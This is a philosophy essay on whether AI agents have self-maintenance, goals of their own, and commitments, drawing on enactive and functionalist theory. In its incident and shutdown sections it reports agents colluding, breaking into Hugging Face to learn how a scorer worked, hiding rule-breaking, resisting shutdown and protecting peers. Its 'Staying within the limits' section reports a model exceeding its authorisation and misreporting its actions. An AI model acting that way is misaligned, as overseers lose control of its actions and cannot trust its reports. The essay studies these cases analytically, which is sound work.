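### What controls the meta-controller?

If control needs meta-control, then meta-control would seem to need regulation too, and so on without end. Gary Watson raised a version of this objection against Frankfurt in 1975. Watson argued that a second-order volition is only another desire. If a first-order desire doesn't count as the person's own until she endorses it, it is unclear why a second-order desire should, unless she endorses that one with a third-order desire. Russell and Wefald's rule faces the same regress, since an agent could always ask whether it is worth calculating the value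 of a calculation.

A control theorist can reply that the top level need only be stable. Nothing supervises the homeostat's rule for moving its switches. The rule stays the same while everything below it changes, and it works as long as some combination of settings suits the surroundings. Similarly, an agent can use a fixed rule of thumb for when to reconsider its plans, such as "only when something important changes", without calculating whether the rule is the best one. Another level is worth adding only if it improves the result enough to justify the resources it uses. In Eslami and Yu's terms, it would also use up some of the shared margin.

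Frankfurt eventually gave a similar answer. In 1971 he wrote that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires, but many critics found this idea of identification obscure. "The Faintest Passion" (1992) explains it as *satisfaction*, a state in which she has no tendency to change the state of her desires. Satisfaction isn't a further desire or judgement, so it needs no endorsement. It is much like an equilibrium, which a system can be in without anything checking that it is.

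This stops the regress, but it doesn't show that the top level is the agent's own. A person can be satisfied because of indoctrination, exhaustion or a drug, and the homeostat's rule is stable even though Ashby chose it. Stability at the top level doesn't settle whether a system can have standards of its own, which is the question enactive theorists tried to answer with self-maintenance.

Control may also form a loop, whereas the objection requires each level to be above the one it regulates. The hunger striker's resolution restrains his hunger, but weeks of hunger can wear down the resolution, and a conversation with his family may change both. Each can regulate the others at different times, so there need not be a top level.

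## Do AI agents have anything to keep viable?

A language-model agent can change its plan, its tools and even its interpretation of the task during a run, so it has a good deal of meta-control. But this doesn't give it a standard of its own. According to enactive theory, it could have one only if it had to keep something going, as a bacterium has to keep its metabolism going.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models have nothing to keep viable. They apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed in 2009, and conclude that a model fails two of them, individuality and normativity, and partly fails the third, interactional asymmetry.

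### The case against language models

To meet the individuality condition, a system must produce or at least sustain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros object that people build language models and keep them running, and that a model's own activity does not even affect it. Its weights are fixed after training, so they are the same after a million conversations as before the first. Only the text carries over from one step to the next. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to work out what he is doing from notes and photographs.

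The normativity condition requires a system to be at risk of falling apart unless it acts, and to be sensitive to that risk. A model's weights do not decay when it answers badly. It does have a standard of success during training, when developers adjust the weights to reduce a *loss function*, a number that measures how far the output is from what they want. For example, if the model gives a probability of 1/4 to the word that came next, the loss is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. But the developers chose this standard, and nothing in the model calculates the loss after training. Barandiaran and Almendros also cite ChatGPT, which could often find a mistake in its earlier answer if a user asked it to look, but otherwise continued as if the answer were correct.

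Interactional asymmetry requires a system to be the source of what it does. A language model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to rolling downhill. But they say the model fails this condition only in part, because each word it writes becomes part of its input and so reshapes the slope.

They describe the model's output as "purpose-structured" but not purposeful. People wrote the training texts with purposes in mind, so a model trained on them can produce a plan or an apology with all the usual parts, although nothing depends on it for the model. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) reach the same verdict about newer agents, including ones that manage a user's calendar or find the best monitor to buy. They add that a person still has to start these interactions.

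### What tools, memory and long runs change

Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that turn a language model into something more like an agent: memory, planning, evaluation of its own output, tools, and interaction with other models. These additions weaken the premise about interactional asymmetry more than the other premises. An agent with tools determines much of what it will read next, because it opens the files, runs the tests and starts the searches. After a single instruction, it may go through thousands of rounds in which nearly all the new input results from its own earlier output. The first instruction still comes from outside, but a plumber also acts when she carries out a customer's request. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such additions make the model more of a source of activity, but deny that this is enough for agency without individuality and normativity.

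The additions also remove some of the evidence about normativity. Developers now train models to check their own reasoning, as Barandiaran and Almendros note, so failing to notice mistakes is no longer a general feature of these systems. The remaining question is whose standard makes something a mistake. A failed test shows an agent that its code is wrong, but that standard comes from the user who wanted the code and whoever wrote the test.

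Barandiaran and Almendros also warned that errors accumulate when nobody corrects them, even if each step is 98 per cent reliable. If a task requires fifty such steps to succeed, the chance of completing it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. They considered it too early to judge whether AI agents could even behave as if they were genuine agents. Performance has improved quickly since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in May 2026 that one model could complete half of the tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. But the argument from the three conditions never depended on agents performing badly.

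Memory weakens the individuality premise only slightly. If the system includes the agent's notes and files, the agent's activity does affect the system. But the notes do not keep the model or the harness in existence. The effect is small on López-Díaz and Gershenson's semantic closure index, which measures the weighted share of a system's "interpreters" that the system itself maintains. Suppose the model and the harness have nine tenths of the total weight, and a script the agent wrote to rerun its tests and report failures has the rest. If the agent maintains only the script, it scores 0.1, compared with 0 for the model by itself.

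The score rises if the boundary also includes the engineers who repair the harness and train the model. A model that maintains none of its own conditions could therefore still be part of a larger organisation that maintains its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that current AI has no viability of its own, however skilled it becomes, but they do not rule out artificial agents. They propose the term *neomachine* for a constructed system that partly produces its own ways of sensing and acting and can revise them as its viability requires. They think that adding more computation to a passive machine will not produce a neomachine.

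### Can a program work out what matters?

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make the more sweeping claim that agency is not computation at all. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, the rules define the possible positions and moves. In a large world, nothing defines the possibilities, and an organism has to discover which of countless features matter before it can reason about them, a process Jaeger and colleagues call *relevance realization*.

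1. Rules of inference apply only to well-defined problems.
2. An organism's surroundings rarely present it with well-defined problems, so it must first turn ill-defined ones into well-defined ones.
3. It does so by a process in which its goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another, so no complete list of them exists in advance.
4. An algorithm can deal only with problems that its rules already contain, explicitly or implicitly.
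5. Relevance realization is therefore not an algorithm, and neither is agency, which depends on it.

Language models make the fourth premise harder to defend. An agent given a one-line complaint about a program of a hundred thousand lines can often find the few lines that matter, although nobody listed the possibilities for it. It can also write a new tool, such as a program that watches a website for changes, and so detect things it could not detect before. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the people who wrote the training texts had already judged what matters in such cases, and that the model's rules implicitly contain their judgements. This is probably true to a large extent, but if we assume that a model's rules implicitly contained every problem it solves, no performance could count against the premise.

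It is also unclear how much a fixed set of rules restricts a system. A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of words and parts of words, but an alphabet is fixed too, and people use it to write about things its inventors never imagined. Jaeger and colleagues themselves compare relevance realization to natural selection, because an organism keeps testing competing strategies against each other. Programs can imitate natural selection, although a programmer usually decides what counts as success.

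That last point is their strongest. An AI agent picks out what is relevant to a task somebody gave it, whereas sugar is relevant to a bacterium because the bacterium would starve without it. But this is the normativity condition again and does not show that computation has a limit.

### Is self-maintenance the right test?

The criticism that enactive theorists exclude machines by building biology into the definition of agency is unfair if taken literally. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life with language-model agents, notes that autopoiesis characterises life by how its processes are organised and not by any particular material. Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that an individual can consist of habits instead of chemistry.

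The complaint is stronger when critics aim it at self-maintenance itself. The 2009 definition began from the rough idea that an agent does something by itself according to a goal or norm, and that idea doesn't require the norm to come from what the system needs to exist. Barandiaran and his co-authors wanted norms that nobody had assigned, and organisms are the clearest examples of systems that have them. But a hunger striker acts on a norm that doesn't come from his need for food, so such norms may have sources other than self-maintenance. Even if people can adopt these norms only because they are alive, showing that nothing else could adopt them would take a further argument.

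Critics can also point out that organisms depend on conditions they did not make. López-Díaz and Gershenson's distinction between resources and constraints answers the simplest examples, since a data centre's electricity is a resource, like a bacterium's sugar. But some organisms rely on others for constraints too. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, has lost the genes for making the main fats in its own membrane and apparently gets them from the aphid. Self-maintenance therefore comes in degrees, and being "reliant on external intervention" is not enough by itself to exclude a system. A language model still differs a great deal from *Buchnera*, because a running model renews no part of itself, while *Buchnera* makes many of its own proteins and dies if it stops.

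Another reply is that deployment and funding select among AI systems much as environments select among organisms. Companies keep the models that customers use, retire the others, and build successors with the methods that worked. On the selected-effects theory, a model could then have the function of giving helpful answers, because such answers kept its predecessors in service. But customers also select among hammers, and nothing is good or bad for a hammer, so this kind of selection does not by itself show that anything is good or bad for a model.

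A defender can respond that a model differs because its behaviour affects whether people keep it. Suppose a model that answers well has a 90 per cent chance of still being in service after a year, and one that answers badly has a 30 per cent chance. By Solé and colleagues' measure, such a model has some agency, because its survival depends on its policy. But unless somebody tells it when it will be retired, it answers the same way whether its retirement is years away or due tomorrow, so it lacks the adaptivity that Di Paolo requires. Here too, selection explains why a system behaves as it does, but it does not explain why anything would matter to the system.

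Functionalists reject the demand for self-maintenance. They define mental capacities by how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, whatever it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that, on this definition, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. A person who reads a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella has drawn a conclusion from a text, and a model can draw the same conclusion. Patrick Butlin argued in 2023 that artificial systems can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency through reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Leonard Dung describes agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning. Neither account requires a system to maintain itself.

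van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold. An agent's actions and goals must always be open to influence from its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its environment. They thought that the language models of the time fell short, but that developers might reach the threshold by combining two existing designs. One gave characters in a simulated town memories and plans, and the other used a language model to plan and run chemistry experiments. Many agents in 2026 combine memory, planning and tools in roughly this way.

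Researchers can test functionalist accounts by blocking one route to a goal and seeing whether the system finds another. The drawback of these accounts is that they count very simple systems as agents. If learning from feedback is enough for agency, a thermostat that learns when to start heating may qualify. Functionalists can accept this and say that the thermostat has very little agency, but they must then give up the idea that an agent's goals must be its own in the enactive sense.

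### Weights, run, persona or service

The dispute is also hard to settle because "the AI agent" can refer to at least four things. Barandiaran and Almendros find it difficult to say which system they are assessing, since the hardware works the same way whatever the model is computing.

| Candidate | What would end it | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Deletion of every copy | Storage, and the company's decision to keep them |
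| A run | A final answer, a crash or a limit on time or cost | The harness, and to some extent the agent's own housekeeping |
| A persona | New training or instructions, or a change of character during a run | Training, standing instructions and the text so far |
| The whole service | Loss of customers, staff, hardware or power | Staff and suppliers, whom customers pay for what the models do |

The weights are the weakest candidate for an agent, although people usually mean the weights when they name a model. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the network from the entities it simulates when it is connected to the world. On that view, a network alone has less agency than a thermostat, because it has no sensor or switch.

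A run has more to maintain. During a long task, an agent may save notes before the harness shortens its context, free disk space, and restart a crashed program. Some of the run's limits are even intrinsic, because the run can destroy itself through its own dynamics, for example by filling the disk so that the harness stops working. An agent that deletes old files to prevent this is regulating its own survival, which the glider could not do.

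But if the agent waits for an hour, its model and harness do not decay, so it is not precarious in the way a bacterium is. People can pause a run, and biologists can freeze *E. coli* for years and revive it, but an active bacterium has to keep working to stay intact. A run is also supposed to end when it completes its task, whereas a bacterium that ceases to exist has failed by the only standard that enactive theorists are sure it has.

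A persona is the character in which a model writes, such as a patient and courteous assistant. It resembles the habit in Egbert's robot because each reply in character becomes part of the text that produces the next, making another such reply more likely. If the text shifts far enough out of character, the persona may disappear. This makes the persona a promising candidate for an individual without a metabolism. However, developers train the character into the weights and repeat it in the standing instructions, and the text does not fade if nobody renews it. To qualify, a persona would have to last through its own activity without those supports.

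An AI service as a whole maintains itself. Customers pay for what the models produce, and the money buys electricity, new chips and the work of the engineers who repair the machines and train the next model. The service can fail, and its actions affect whether it does. But people carry out much of this maintenance, so any agency here belongs to a firm, and the model is one of the parts that keep the firm going.

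### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides a test of these ideas. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in closed environments. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to an article in the online magazine Social Europe, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found another way to get the answers, but they wrongly expected a scorer to check their methods, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents reportedly ended their own runs to get information for the others, and a few refused to take part.

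The article concludes that the agents had no real agency, which it defines as the capacity to originate one's own goals. Real agents would have questioned absurd tasks or broken out to be free. These systems had no judgement or discomfort of their own to overcome, as a person following an absurd order would. Developers had trained them to help one another, and such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves to work in parallel, so "sacrifice" means little here. The refusals were chance variation, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

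Some of this is convincing, since an agent that ends its own run so easily shows no sign of a stake in the run's continuation. But the claim that a real agent would have tried to free itself assumes that every agent wants to be free, which is part of the dispute. The argument from chance variation is also weak, because copies of one person put in the same difficult situation many times might not all decide alike either. It would be more informative to see whether the refusals followed reasons, for example whether the agents that refused would have gone ahead with permission.

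"Obedience" doesn't quite fit what happened either. The instructions said how to solve the tasks as well as what to find, but the agents ignored the instructions on method and tried to hide that they had. They seem to have pursued the score they expected more than the task as written. This supports the other reading, that the incident shows agency without any stake in persisting. The agents kept pursuing a goal, found new routes when the first was blocked, and worked together for days. A functionalist would count this as strong evidence of agency and would not expect the agents to preserve themselves when ending a run served the goal better.

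An agent that ended its run gave up its own chance of success, which still needs explaining. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that training by reward ought to discourage this. It hypothesizes that developers trained the agents in groups, where the others' gains can outweigh one agent's loss. Suppose an agent gives up a guaranteed reward of 1, and the information it gains raises the chance of the same reward by 10 percentage points for each of twenty others. The group loses 1 and gains an expected 2. Training would encourage this sacrifice if it used the group's total reward, but not if it used each agent's own reward.

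If that is right, the agent that has to stay viable may not be the single run. *Liquid intelligence*, another post on LessWrong, suggests treating the whole collective as "one fragmentary agent" powered by many models, and calls this an unproven hypothesis. Training gives a model little reason to distinguish sharply between its own text and another model's, so it may treat a message from another run as part of its own work. The collective could then remain viable when a run ends, as a body does when it loses a cell it no longer needs.

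The collective did something like self-repair. Social Europe reports that the agents had found ways to communicate during earlier training, and that they rebuilt their channels after a clean-up wiped them. But training had reinforced this behaviour, and the channels helped the agents complete their tasks. A better test of self-repair would be whether the agents maintained the channels when no task remained. Some agents kept helping others after finishing their own tasks, but this was rare, and the agents they helped still had tasks to complete.

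### Resisting shutdown

Models sometimes resist shutdown in tests, which looks like better evidence that they have something to keep viable. They may also protect other agents. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which agents acted, without being told to, to stop other agents from being deleted.

Persistence can be a means to almost any goal, since a system that no longer runs cannot complete its task. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task and its replacement would have a 50 per cent chance. If completing the task is the agent's only goal, it has a reason to resist replacement, but that reason disappears if the replacement also has a 90 per cent chance. Researchers could test whether a model resists replacement only for this reason by telling it that an equally capable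 successor will finish the work. If it still resists, persistence may be a goal in its own right, but the model may also be imitating the many stories in its training data about machines that resist being shut down.

A *constitutive* norm applies to a system because of what the system must do to exist at all, which makes it different from both a means and a goal. On the enactive account, a bacterium has such a norm, but it doesn't have a goal of surviving as a person does, because nothing in it represents its own survival. A system can therefore have survival as a constitutive norm without ever resisting something it recognises as a threat. A model can also resist shutdown without having such a norm.

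Developers could train a model to put protecting its weights above every other goal. They could also train it to delete its weights after a single task, and it would work just as well until then. A bacterium cannot replace survival with another standard in this way, because it has to keep renewing itself to remain a bacterium.

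## Do AI agents hold commitments?

A system can hold commitments even if it has no stake in its own survival. The hunger striker kept a commitment that killed him, so an agent that readily ends its own run might still be committed to something. Whether it is depends on three questions, which can have different answers: whether it keeps pursuing a goal, whether the goal is its own, and whether it holds itself to a norm, treating falling short as its own failure.

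Staying on a goal is different from holding oneself to it. A conscript who marches all day because an officer is watching stays on a goal, but the goal is the army's, and he may not care whether he marches well. A student who gives up on her thesis and is ashamed of quitting has not stayed on her goal, but the goal was her own and she still holds herself to it.

### Finishing long tasks

The best-known evidence that AI agents can stay on a goal comes from METR, which measures a model's 50 per cent *time horizon*, the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a METR post from January 2026, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An agent that lost track of its goal every few minutes could hardly complete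 tasks of that length.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 50 per cent horizon is also a lenient measure. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task and completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take about five hours, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take about 14 minutes.

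Even a reliable score would not measure persistence directly. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that tests of task completion, including METR's, measure agency and intelligence together. An agent that tries eleven approaches and fails shows more persistence than a more intelligent agent that succeeds on its first attempt without meeting an obstacle, but it gets a lower score.

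Boddy and Joseph propose to measure a model's agency by three properties: its *goal persistence* (whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles), how rigid its preferences are, and how far it can operate without human oversight. They would train simple classifiers to detect these properties in the model's internal activity, then adjust that activity to increase or decrease each one. They have not yet shown that this works.

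### Staying within the limits

An instruction usually sets limits as well as a goal, and persistence in pursuing the goal can make an agent worse at respecting the limits. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

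Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become less prone to stopping before it finished complex tasks. It also reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. For example, when a password is refused, the user may want the agent to find a way around the refusal or to respect it as a limit, and the error message can be the same in both cases.

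How well such an agent stays on its goal depends on whether the goal includes the limits. Suppose one model finishes 60 per cent of its tasks and stays within scope in 95 per cent of those, while another finishes 90 per cent and stays within scope in 60 per cent of those. The second finishes far more tasks, but it does what the user asked, limits included, only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the first.

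Misunderstanding does not explain every case in which a model crosses a limit. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyberattacks. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

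### Is there one agent that persists?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt. They argue that language-model agents are not "normal agents", because something can pursue a goal over time only if it remains the same agent over time. They set four conditions:

- *Identifiability*: an observer can tell the agent from its surroundings and from other agents.
- *Continuity*: it remains the same agent during a run.
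- *Persistence*: it remains the same agent from one run to another.
- *Consistency*: its description, aims and actions do not contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett think that language models undermine all four. A model is stateless, since it carries over nothing but the text. It is stochastic, because it draws its output at random from the probabilities it calculates. Small changes in wording can greatly change its output. It receives everything as text or similar symbols, so it responds only to descriptions of the world.

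They say that adding memory, tools and planning helps but doesn't solve these problems. Memory is only more text for the model to read, and the model may contradict it. Two agents can share a model and part of a memory store, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or one. Tool use leaves records that help an observer track an agent, but the model still chooses tools by the same sensitive and partly random process. A written plan can fail after one contradictory step.

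The argument from statelessness is weak if the agent is the whole system of model, harness and accumulated text, just as a laptop has a memory even though its processor keeps very little between tasks. Randomness need not prevent an agent from having a stable goal either, since different sequences of actions can achieve the same goal. That agents complete long tasks is also evidence of considerable continuity within a run, though not necessarily between runs.

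Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies vary too. They reply that a person persists no matter how others describe her, and a company persists through stable legal practices, while a language-model agent can change when someone rewords its description. This is their strongest point about commitment, because a promise is supposed to keep binding the one who made it.

Suppose an agent promises a user on Monday that it will never write to her clients, and a new run begins on Tuesday. If the harness saved the promise in a file, the new run can read it and comply. Otherwise the promise has left no trace, because making it did not change the weights. Someone with severe amnesia can also keep a promise that she reads about in her diary, but she has to regard it as her own. It is hard to tell whether the new run regards the promise as its own or just treats it as another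 instruction.

Perrier and Bennett suspect that any gain in stability would make such agents less versatile. They do not conclude that people should stop using them, but they want developers to measure how well each arrangement of model and harness preserves an agent's identity before, during and after deployment.

### Which part does the persisting?

An agent's persistence may be largely due to the software around the model, called the harness. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares the boundary between model and harness to Descartes' division between mind and body. The harness carries out the model's requests, but it often also controls when to retry, when to stop, what to remember and what the model may do. The model has no information about these choices unless the harness includes it in the model's input text.

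A harness can run a set of tests after every attempt and restart the model until they all pass. Together, the harness and model have something like Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but a few lines of ordinary code set the condition for giving up, so the system would be just as persistent with a different model. The paper calls this *exogenous* control, because it lies outside the learned model, and contrasts it with *endogenous* control, which the model has learned.

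People also use outside devices to keep their commitments. The thesis writer may ask a friend to change her streaming password until June. This doesn't make her less committed, because she arranged it for the sake of her plan. A harness would be better evidence of an agent's commitment if the agent had set up the retry rule itself and could have removed it.

The location of control matters even more for limits. If the harness blocks outside websites, the model cannot open them, whatever it is disposed to do, so the agent's compliance shows only that its developers built a good barrier. Compliance can show something about the agent's own commitments only when the limit is set by an instruction alone, because it then depends on how the model treats that instruction.

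Developers can limit a model to giving advice and leave all action to people. This allows more oversight, but people may still trust bad advice. Alternatively, developers can build *integrated agents*, which learn for themselves when to act, stop, recover and update their memory. These agents may cope better with disturbances, but they are harder to inspect and restrain from outside.

Current agents are moving towards the integrated design. Companies increasingly sell the model and harness as a single product, which makes the boundary between them harder to see. When developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks with many steps, it can also learn rules about stopping and recovering that the harness used to supply. A model that has learned to persist will keep going even in a harness with no retry rule. But strong rewards for results can teach it to exploit gaps in how its developers measure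 success.

Researchers can test whether an agent's persistence comes from the model or the harness by changing one and keeping the other. If the agent still persists when they change the harness's prompts, memory format and stopping rules, then the model has learned to persist. According to the paper, even superficial changes to a harness can alter an agent's behaviour considerably, so a result from one harness is poor evidence about the model.

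### Does the goal have to start with the agent?

Persistence can't show whose goal an agent is pursuing. Many people think that an AI agent's goals cannot be its own, however firmly it pursues them, for roughly this reason:

1. People set an AI agent's final goals through training and instructions.
2. Any other goal that the agent forms is a means to those.
3. A goal that derives from someone else's goal is not the agent's own.
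4. Therefore, an AI agent has no goals of its own.

The first two premises describe most present systems fairly well. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say people mostly specify the goals of current AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. For example, a self-driving taxi chooses the route to a destination its passenger has set. But Chai and Railton do not think agency requires goals to come from outside. People and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans.

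The third premise is the weakest, because human goals have outside origins too. Chai and Railton note that people acquire most of their goals through social learning. If the thesis writer wants a doctorate because her mother brought her up to admire scholars, nobody would conclude that the thesis is her mother's project.

"Derives" can also mean two different things. One goal can derive from another historically, as the thesis writer's ambition derives from her mother's. Or a goal can be a means to another, as buying a train ticket is a means to getting to Leeds. If the argument is about history, the third premise would imply that people's goals are not their own either. If it is about means and ends, the premise may be true, but it doesn't apply to the agent's final goal. An agent told to fix a bug may have no further goal that fixing it serves. The user has one, but it is not among the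 agent's reasons.

This refutes the argument but doesn't show that the agent's goal is its own, since a thermostat's set point isn't a means to a further goal either. The thesis writer's goal most plausibly became hers because she can now ask whether she still wants a doctorate, weigh it against other things she cares about, and drop it for reasons her mother would reject.

It also matters who else can change the goal. A mother can influence her daughter but can't replace the daughter's ambitions overnight, whereas a developer can give an agent a new final goal by editing a sentence. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies agents on a similar basis. An agent is *delegated* if it has a mandate to act on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. It is *autonomous* if it has no such mandate, even if its goals came from outside. By this test, a program that plays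 chess against itself is autonomous, and an agent that writes code for a developer is delegated.

A mandate, however, concerns authority, not ownership in the thesis writer's sense. An employee under a mandate may care about the work more than her employer does, while the chess program has no mandate and still cannot ask whether chess is worth playing. Ferreira also holds that a capable system can lose its agency if it drifts outside what it was authorised to do. That may be a reasonable way to define a good assistant, but it doesn't work as a definition of an agent, because an accountant who embezzles is as much an agent as an honest one.

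### Commitment and conformance

Even a goal that an agent has made its own need not be a norm to which it holds itself. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, offers the most detailed proposal for testing whether an AI system holds itself to a norm. He starts from the difference between *conforming* to a norm, which is behaving as it requires, and being *committed* to it. Someone can conform by accident or for fear of punishment. Someone can also be committed and fail, and blame makes sense only when there has been a failure. The two distinctions give four cases, where X is a norm:

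| | Complies with X | Violates X |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to X | Moral agent, deserves praise | Accountable, and blameworthy unless there is an excuse |
| Not committed to X | Mere conformance, deserves no praise | Incompetent, not accountable |

Developers usually train and test for the left-hand column. If a self-driving car has never broken a speed limit, that record doesn't show which row of the column it belongs in.

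Fleig-Goldstein follows Bilgrami in distinguishing commitments from dispositions, including dispositions to acquire other dispositions. Someone may be disposed to become addicted to social media without thinking she ought to. Philosophers usually explain the difference in terms of reasons, but engineers build systems from causal mechanisms, and it isn't clear which mechanisms would make a system sensitive to reasons.

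Researchers might look inside a model for a belief that it ought to follow a norm, but Fleig-Goldstein thinks this will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Researchers have trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it takes a statement to be true, but the classifiers can fail when someone negates the statement. Another method treats the probability that a model will assent to a statement as its degree of belief, but this fails if the model has a reason to lie. He therefore looks for a pattern of behaviour that is necessary and sufficient for commitment, without claiming that commitment consists in that pattern.

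### Doing one's best as the limits change

The pattern depends on *resource-rationality*, which means doing as well as possible with limited resources. It relates four things: a strategy, a goal, an environment and a set of constraints. Let C be the constraints, Π(C) the strategies that a system with those constraints could use, and V(π) how well strategy π achieves the goal in that environment. Then π is resource-rational if

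V(π) ≥ V(π′) for every π′ in Π(C).

For Fleig-Goldstein, a constraint can be any material fact about a system that impedes its performance, including a person's blood sugar or the text in front of a language model. Any behaviour is therefore the best possible given enough constraints. But a researcher has to find the facts that cause the errors, and can't just stipulate that the system makes them. The researcher also chooses the goal, so the test doesn't depend on guessing what the system wants.

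*Meta-reflection* is the capacity to remain resource-rational when the constraints change. To test for it, a researcher changes the constraints from C to C′ and checks whether the system's strategy is now the best in Π(C′). The capacity is *unbounded* if the system passes the test for every constraint the researcher might change, and *bounded* if it passes for only some.

The forager illustrates this if its goal is to get as far from the food as possible and return alive, and the constraint is how much energy it can store. As with its promises, the farthest it can safely go is position 1 with 4 units and position 2 with 5. A forager that always turns back at position 1 is resource-rational with 4 units. With 5 it could go further, and with 2 it dies as it reaches the food. A second forager takes another step outwards only if it has at least three more units of energy than steps back to the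 food. It turns back at the best point whether it can store 2, 5 or 7 units, so it has a meta-reflective capacity with respect to storage.

Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes meta-reflection from ordinary robustness by counting only adaptation to changes that make the goal harder or easier to achieve. Robustness also covers changes that don't affect the difficulty. Someone who does equally well in an exam with 45 minutes instead of an hour has adapted, but someone who does equally well when the exam is printed on blue paper has not. The adaptation may be hidden, as when a duck paddles harder against a current and keeps the same speed. Researchers then have to look for signs of extra effort, such as sweat in a person or longer computation in a model.

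### How strong a commitment is

Fleig-Goldstein measures a commitment by what breaks it. Let B(S) be the set of constraints under which system S stops doing its best for the goal. S₁ is more strongly committed than S₂ if

B(S₁) ⊊ B(S₂),

which means that everything that breaks S₁'s commitment also breaks S₂'s, and something else breaks S₂'s as well.

He imagines three vegans. The first eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else, or when refusing would be rude. The second eats it only when she is starving on a desert island. The third would rather die. Each is more committed than the one before. But someone who eats meat only out of hunger is neither more nor less committed than someone who eats it only out of politeness, because neither person's set of exceptions contains the other's.

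The test can also distinguish a weak commitment to a strict norm from a firm commitment to a lenient one. Two people on the island eat meat, but one thinks it is wrong and the other thinks survival is a legitimate exception. Fleig-Goldstein predicts that training in self-control might stop the first from eating meat but would have no effect on the second, who is already following their own norm.

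This measure works best for similar systems. A person and a language model will rarely be comparable because they face different limits, such as starvation for a vegan and the context window for a model. Researchers could use the measure to compare successive versions of a model. Reports suggest that GPT-6.1 Astra was more committed than its predecessor to finishing tasks and less committed to staying within scope, although nobody has tested this with the measure.

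### People, dogs and language models

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that people probably have some unbounded commitments, since many would not harm a child under any pressure. Dogs have bounded ones. A dog that has learned not to take food from the table may give in when the temptation grows or the punishment stops. Some dogs resist a good deal, though, and it doesn't matter to Fleig-Goldstein that they learned to through reward and punishment. Experiments suggest that dogs look guilty when they expect a scolding, whether or not they have done anything, though owners often take the look to mean that a dog knows it has done wrong. He concludes that dogs' commitments are too weak to make them responsible.

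Fleig-Goldstein takes a language model's initial training as given, as one would take a person's evolution and upbringing, and tests the finished model by changing its prompts. A misleading prompt is a constraint because it makes the goal harder to achieve. In his main example, which uses two older models, GPT-3 would often apologise and agree when a user told it that 3 + 3 was 7, while GPT-4 still answered 6. He infers that GPT-4 has a real but bounded commitment to norms of rationality.

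One sum is weak evidence for that. GPT-4 may have learned to resist false corrections of simple arithmetic, which would be the kind of first-order disposition he wants to distinguish from commitment. A better test would combine false corrections with harder problems, long conversations and less computation, and measure whether the model both kept its answer and changed its method.

He also describes failures, such as an image generator that draws an elephant when a user asks for a room without one. When the user complains, the generator apologises and draws another elephant. Committed people make mistakes too, so the first elephant doesn't count against a commitment, but the repeated failure to correct the mistake does. He calls the commitments of such systems "alien" because they break under conditions that would hardly affect a person, such as a few altered pixels on a picture of a stop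 sign.

### Two counterexamples

If commitment requires meta-reflection, nobody can be committed to something without being able to adapt in its service. Consider a man with severe memory loss who has promised to phone his daughter every Sunday but forgets. She gives him a notebook, a calendar and a clock that shows the day. Each gives him a better strategy, but he forgets to use them. Whenever she mentions it, he is ashamed and resolves to do better. He is committed by Bilgrami's standard, because he criticises himself and tries to improve, but he seems not to be by Fleig-Goldstein's.

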